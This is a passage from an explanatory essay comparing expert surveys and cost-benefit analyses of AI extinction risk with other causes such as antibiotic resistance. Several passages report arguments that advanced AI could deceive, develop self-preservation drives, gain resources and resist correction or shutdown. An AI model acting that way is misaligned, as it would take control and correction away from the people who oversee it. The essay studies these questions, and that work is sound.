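Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suggested that busy, senior people would often do the same. If sceptics are more likely to decline, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are.

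Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Those with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. But this hardly affected the results, because 59% of the highly cited respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

AI Impacts also checked whether people with a special interest in the subject had pushed up the results. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% among those who had thought about them a lot. This difference may arise because thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

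These checks can't fully replace the answers of the 85% who didn't respond. If 48% of them would have given at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, instead of the 58% among respondents, the median for the whole group would fall just below 5%:

15% × 58% + 85% × 48% = 49.5%

The headline figure is therefore fairly fragile, but the finding that many researchers see a serious risk is not. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a probability of 5% or more, a third of everyone invited would still have done so.

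### What did the researchers want done?

Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would do what people literally asked for instead of what they wanted, which is one way of describing misalignment. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Their view that the problem is real but doesn't have to come first was a mild version of Ng's.

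Researchers were more supportive of safety research in general. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as any work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI, so someone worried only about biased hiring software could agree. Respondents were comparing with the priority it had in 2023, so the answers can't show whether they would want a further increase today.

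Despite support for more safety research, respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. More than half thought people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Expecting powerful AI sooner didn't make the researchers more worried about it. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. LEAP's experts, by contrast, thought an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one.

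### Ranking 24 risks from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 24 AI risks mentioned in the last section, gave experts more time to reconsider their answers. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds. They rated how severe each risk in their own area of expertise would be by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and how likely each level of harm was.

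These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes further measures against them:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical, affordable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
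| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The scores are so close that the order means little. Ranking the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe would also change the order. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance, well above the figure for false information, but it isn't in the top five because the ranking uses average severity, which also includes smaller, likelier harms.

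Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cited the two 12% figures in an article about engineered pathogens, but this survey defines catastrophe so broadly that either figure could include a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms at their thresholds for deaths, financial losses and other damage may not be equally bad.

The percentages for separate risks also can't simply be combined, because the risks aren't independent. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one disaster could make several of the forecasts come true. Only if 18 risks were independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, could the chance of at least one be calculated as 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

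Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed about which risks mattered most. Saeri and colleagues asked each of them to choose three top concerns from the whole list, and only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, from AI developers to the general public. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of the experts rating within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". This is striking because consensus should be easier in the middle of the scale. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point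 of a median of 3, but only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5.

Agreement after feedback is also weaker evidence than agreement without it. An expert may change a rating because of a good argument or just because everyone else's rating was different. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but experts may still assume that the majority is right.

### Why do AI experts disagree?

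One explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) It found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

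Yudkowsky and Soares use instrumental convergence to argue that most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and resist correction, but only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who did were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, only 15% of those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

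Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but his evidence is limited. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing about it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

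Field's survey included a small experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including one by Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

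Experts can also hold views that look contradictory. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a cyberattack on a power grid.

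Field's sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. About 10% of the people he contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded his work.

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 is a much clearer example of how the choice of sample can affect results. Nate Soares gave a public talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then had a conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

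Before Soares's lecture, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. People who go to an evening lecture with that title are also likely to be worried already.

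The audience's views on the 2023 extinction statement, which Kestin and Soares quoted exactly, support this explanation. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The two groups differed in age, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

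After the event, the median answer rose to between 60% and 80%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers may have learned something important, or been easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, such as Narayanan, speak for an hour instead.

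### Asking AI models the same question

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the extinction questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

The models' 241 answers are not independent of each other, because language models learn from text that people have written, which probably includes the AI Impacts survey and many articles about it. Models that learned from the same sources would give similar answers and repeat any mistakes in those sources. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train models to give measured answers to controversial questions, which may make them more likely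 to answer 10% than 0% or 70%.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. More capable models may understand better what AI can do, or they may just have absorbed more writing by people worried about AI. Kauk suggests that developers could test this by leaving published estimates out of a model's training. Until someone runs that test, the models' answers are poor evidence that the researchers are right.

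### Expert opinion about something that has never happened

Averaging more AI researchers' answers wouldn't remove an error that most of them share. Researchers can't observe a superintelligence, and they read many of the same papers, so their errors could all be in the same direction. By contrast, when a crowd guesses the number of sweets in a jar they can all see, the average is often close because some people guess too high and others too low.

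AI researchers also know much more about some parts of the question than others. They can judge whether a training method is likely to give a model the intended goals, but they have no special knowledge of how an army would respond to a hostile AI or whether governments would act on an early warning. An estimate of extinction risk depends on all of these. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

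Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis and wanted funders to pay for one. They are right that a few minutes' thought can't produce a reliable probability. Narrower questions would be more useful, such as whether a given monitoring method will still work on next year's models, because researchers know the subject and can soon check their answers.

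AI Impacts gives a good reason to ask researchers about extinction anyway. People used to say that nobody who worked on AI was worried about it, which would have been reassuring if true. The survey is strong evidence that it is false. Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million is 500,000 times lower than the researchers' median, and only part of that gap can come from their question being broader. He could still be right, but his estimate doesn't represent the view of his field.

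None of these surveys can settle whether AI is a bigger problem than antibiotic resistance, because none included that comparison. The closest is a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone could agree with that and still think nuclear war much more likely. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of nuclear weapons or resistant bacteria, so even if they had ranked all three risks, they would have been experts only on AI.

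## How charities and economists rank AI against other problems

Charities have to compare AI with problems such as disease and nuclear war when they decide what to fund, which surveys of AI researchers don't do. 80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world's problems ranked by scale, neglectedness and solvability. Coefficient Giving, an American funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, uses almost the same criteria. It spreads its grants across several causes, including AI, pandemics, global health and farm animals.

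The two organisations' views are not independent. 80,000 Hours draws on Coefficient Giving's research, and Coefficient Giving has been its largest funder.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they spend on it. That might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. With this definition, the three criteria combine into one formula:

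lives saved per extra dollar = (lives at stake × share solved by doubling the spending) ÷ current spending

Suppose a disease kills a million people, governments spend $1 billion on it, and doubling the spending would prevent 10% of the deaths. The extra $1 billion would save 100,000 lives, at $10,000 each. If governments already spent $10 billion, and doubling the spending still saved 100,000 lives, each would cost $100,000.

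The formula's results are only as reliable as the numbers people put into it. In 2016, 80,000 Hours published scores under which AI risk was over a thousand times more promising to work on than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The organisation later dropped numerical scores. A reply in the online discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* explains that the rough calculations weren't really the basis for the organisation's views and made the ranking look more precise than it was.

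In June 2025 it merged its separate categories into something closer to a single ranking, as 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes. This is roughly how the list stood in 2026:

| Position | Problems |
|---|---|
| Top three, nearly tied | Losing control of advanced AI; people using AI to concentrate power; engineered pandemics |
| Emerging problems that few people work on | The moral status of digital minds; gradual loss of power to AI; AI tools for better decisions; the governance of space; new weapons made with AI |
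| Lower priorities | War between great powers; factory farming; wild animal suffering; global health; climate change |

Nuclear war and antibiotic resistance don't have their own entries. Nuclear war comes closest to war between great powers, and resistance to global health.

80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in some ways. It decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI and has stopped actively investigating unrelated problems. As a result, its view of AI is more current than its view of global health, which relies mostly on older research.

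The order depends heavily on a few beliefs. 80,000 Hours expects AGI to transform the world, possibly soon, gives weight to future generations and animals, and is willing to back work that may well achieve nothing. Without these beliefs, AI would stand out less, and someone who gave no weight to animals might put global health first.

But the ranking depends less on concern for future generations than people might expect. 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first for someone who counted only people alive today, if they expected transformative AGI by 2030. Expecting AGI in 2070 instead could lead someone to disagree with the list more than having different values would.

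A particular person also can't decide what to do from a problem's rank alone. An experienced microbiologist might achieve far more against resistant bacteria than as a beginner in AI safety. Similarly, 80,000 Hours thinks economists should usually apply economics to a pressing problem instead of retraining as biologists.

### How much money each problem gets

80,000 Hours gives these rough annual figures for government and charitable spending:

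| Area | Annual spending |
|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion, an upper estimate |
| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion, an upper estimate |
| Climate change | $100 billion, leaving out more than $1 trillion of other climate finance |
| Welfare in the United States | $1.7 trillion |

About 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and only tens work directly on preventing anyone from using AI to concentrate power. Companies, by contrast, invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful.

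How neglected a problem looks depends on what counts as working on it. The world spent about $130 billion on preventing and reducing disease outbreaks in 2024, but most of that would do little against a new engineered virus. 80,000 Hours thinks less than $100 million probably goes to the most effective work against the worst pandemics. The first figure is more than 1,000 times the second, so someone could call pandemics either well funded or badly neglected.

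AI spending is just as hard to classify. A company that trains a chatbot not to lie is both improving a product and doing a kind of alignment work. Counting all such work would make AI safety look much less neglected, although some of it may not help with a superintelligence.

Spending on antibiotic resistance is even harder to add up, because vaccines, sewers and clean hospitals all reduce resistance but come out of other budgets. Some funding is specifically for resistance. In 2020 drug companies set up the AMR Action Fund with about $1 billion to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. In 2024 UN members called for $100 million to help countries fund their national plans. These are one-off sums for parts of the problem, so comparing them with annual spending on AI alignment wouldn't show which is more neglected.

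### Comparing AI with antibiotic resistance

Naghavi and colleagues forecast 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. With 8.2 billion people alive, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.48% chance that AI kills everyone:

39.1 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.48%

If the catastrophe killed fewer people, it would have to be more likely to match resistance:

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Chance by 2050 that would match resistance |
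|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1.64 billion | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 0.95% |
| 100% | 8.2 billion | 0.48% |

The first row is the smallest disaster that counts as a global catastrophe in LEAP's survey. The panel's median forecasts for 2050 give such a catastrophe a 5% chance if AI progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is slow. That means at least 41 million expected deaths with rapid progress and at least 8.2 million with slow progress. With rapid progress, AI causes slightly more expected deaths than antibiotic resistance even if the catastrophe is the minimum size. With slow progress, AI matches resistance only if the average catastrophe kills 3.9 billion people, nearly half of humanity.

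Anyone who uses the 5% figure is therefore assuming rapid progress. If the average catastrophe would kill 20% of humanity and only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, rapid progress must have more than about a 35% chance for AI to cause more expected deaths than antibiotic resistance.

These forecasts are also medians, but expected deaths depend on the mean. A few very high answers can raise the mean, as they did in the survey of AI researchers. If the panel's mean for slow progress were five times its median, AI would rank higher even if the catastrophe killed only 10% of humanity.

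Counting deaths also treats every death alike. Much of the forecast increase in deaths from resistance is among people over 70, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Counting lost years of life would therefore make AI rank higher relative to resistance. But the catastrophe forecasts leave out the lives that AI might save, including those of patients with resistant infections.

### What another billion dollars would do

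The totals don't show where extra money would save more lives. Suppose $1 billion could prevent 391,000 deaths from antibiotic resistance, 1% of the forecast total. To save as many people in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points.

That is within the range researchers consider plausible. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that people who study existential risks typically expect an effective project to lower the risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. This would save between 82,000 and 8.2 million lives, counting only people now alive. The money could therefore do anywhere from about a fifth as much good as the invented resistance programme to about 21 times as much.

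Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, stresses that a project can also backfire. A safety technique might make AI more useful, for example, and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. In one scenario that her colleague Laura Duffy examined, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that the effect is good if there is one. Suppose a good effect lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a bad one raises it by half as much:

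20% × (55% × 0.01 − 45% × 0.005) = 0.00065 percentage points

At $1 billion, the project would save about 53,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $19,000 each. If it were certain to work, it would cost about $1,200 per life. The best global health charities can save a life for around $3,000, so they look better than the project once the chance of failure or harm is counted.

Duffy compared the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets and work on existential risks, counting effects on people over the next three generations. Nets were roughly as cost-effective as projects that lower the risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. Projects that lower it by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets, and even very implausible assumptions raised this to only about 100 times. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer, campaigns to free hens from cages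 were at least as cost-effective as work on existential risks in every plausible scenario.

This is a much smaller advantage than the thousandfold one in 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores. With an advantage this small, the details of a project matter more than the problem it addresses. For example, a good malaria charity will save more lives than a mediocre AI project, even if AI is the larger danger.

Percentages can exaggerate what AI safety work achieves. 80,000 Hours equates a 1% reduction in the risk of human extinction with saving about 80 million lives. That is correct if 1% means one percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4%. Cutting a 5% risk by 1% of its value, to 4.95%, would save about 4 million.

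### A case that counts only Americans

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example when they set road safety rules. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than LEAP's.

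They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers and calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

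1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
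4. The benefit might not come for ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored. The calculation is cautious because it uses a low value for each life and a high discount rate, and leaves out smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent.

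The weakest estimate is that the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what people know about this one, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it is a guess. By their method, the package would cost more than it was worth if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

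Their argument is also mostly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, at most $10 billion is for AI. The package could be worth the money even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

The AI part is cheap enough to justify separately, though. If lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate of a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would probably think even that reduction impossible. For anyone who puts the risk at 1% over the decade, it would mean removing about 1/650 of the risk.

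Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base their policies on the value of future generations. Someone who gives enough weight to people not yet born could justify nearly any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, including large cuts to pensions and medical care. Voters would reject such a policy, so it wouldn't protect anyone for long. People who care about the distant future can still try to persuade others to pay for measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges.

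### Jones's much larger estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also ignores future generations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), but reaches a far higher figure. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average annual GDP per person.

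The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's main example assumes:

- a 1% chance that AI causes extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on preventing it;
- that money can remove at most half of this risk;
- that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's practical conclusion that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

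However, the main example seems to be miscalculated. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years costs roughly $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's formula seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the reduction in risk from ten years. The simulations use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

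Spending even 1% of GDP is hard to justify on the assumptions in his main example. Over ten years it would cost $8,500 per person and lower the risk of extinction by about 0.033 percentage points, a reduction worth around $3,300. The spending would break even if the chance of extinction were about 2.5% instead of 1%. The AI researchers' median of 5% is above that threshold, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no ten-year limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is far below it.

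Jones may also underestimate how much the first few billion dollars would achieve, because his formula makes small sums only slightly more effective per dollar than large ones. In a field with about 1,000 researchers, the first extra money could pay for the most promising experiments, while $310 billion a year would come to $310 million per researcher. The case for spending several times today's $1 billion is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 300 times as much.

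More money may not be enough if companies are racing each other. Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

### Thorstad's objection

People who care about the distant future often argue that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable because it would save all the generations that could follow. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this conclusion conflicts with the belief that extinction is likely. If every century is dangerous, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one.

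His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century secures its value, v, and the expected value of later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, where r is the risk per century. The total is v/r, so if the risk is 20% per century, survival is worth five centuries of human life.

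Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. Their chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the initial risk is 20% or 2%. If the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and these two effects cancel out.

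A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, but Thorstad disputes that its value is astronomical. Lowering this century's risk by one trillionth would be worth only a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

He also considers what happens if later centuries are more valuable, perhaps because more people are alive or their lives are better. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century. If value grows with the square of time, that cut is worth 4.5 times as much as this century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 times as much. A higher extinction risk therefore makes the same proportional cut less valuable, even when the future keeps improving.

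The result depends on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people learn to control their new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth:

2% × 1,000 = 20 centuries

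That is 200 times the value in the simple model, but it holds only if the dangerous period is short. If the 20% risk lasts for ten more centuries, humanity will probably die out before reaching safety, and the same cut is worth only about 2.2 centuries.

AI is one of the better reasons to expect extinction risk to fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk from superintelligence doesn't recur, because either superintelligence is impossible or people have to survive its arrival only once. A friendly superintelligence might also remove other dangers, for example by stopping anyone from releasing an engineered virus. That would require it to stay friendly and powerful for a very long time, and a system with so much control would be dangerous in other ways.

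Other reasons are weaker. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper, that new technology may create dangers faster than spending removes them. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, though probably not from a hostile AI that could follow them.

In an online discussion, Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk can still have astronomical value, on many assumptions, if there is even a one in a million chance that the current period of high risk (the "time of perils") will end soon enough and leave the world safe enough. His objection therefore shows that the argument from future generations depends on an uncheckable guess about how dangerous the world will be centuries from now, but it doesn't refute the argument.

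Shulman and Thornley's case does not depend on this dispute because it requires no assumption about later centuries. A health minister can decide that AI safety is worth funding without settling the argument over the time of perils.

### Does AGI make other work pointless?

If AGI is coming soon, a charity might question whether to fund work on anything else. A friendly AGI might cure resistant infections within a few years, and a hostile one might kill the patients whom new antibiotics would have saved. AGI might also change the world so much that today's plans become useless, in which case it could make sense for the charity to save its money and wait.

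The hope for a cure rests on the assumption that a lack of intelligence holds medicine back. A very capable AI could probably invent better antibiotics, but people would still have to test them, pay for them and get them to patients, as with the candidates AI has found so far. Farmers who profit from giving antibiotics to livestock could also use AI to lobby against limits.

The possibility of extinction from AI reduces the value of work on other problems less than it seems to. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone before a health programme produces its benefits, the programme keeps 90% of its expected value. People also don't stop fighting malaria because there might be a nuclear war.

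Waiting is also risky, because scientists leave a field that has no funding, and a government that wanted to restart it after AGI arrived might find few people who still knew how. Uncertainty about the future is also a problem for AI safety research, since current methods may not work on future systems.

A more moderate view is that AGI reduces the value of other work, perhaps by half. Clatterbuck rejects any such general reduction because AI could also make some problems worse, and so make work on them more valuable. For instance, if AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, a laboratory that can quickly identify new infections becomes more useful. The same laboratory could help doctors choose antibiotics that still work.

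If AGI may arrive soon, the value of a health project depends heavily on how quickly it starts saving lives. Suppose a hospital hygiene programme would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years, but AGI arrives after ten years and either cures every infection or kills everyone. The programme would still have saved 10,000 people, half as many as without AGI. A new antibiotic that takes 15 years to develop would have saved nobody. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s therefore has good reason to prefer the hygiene programme to the antibiotic, but little reason to abandon work on antibiotic resistance altogether.
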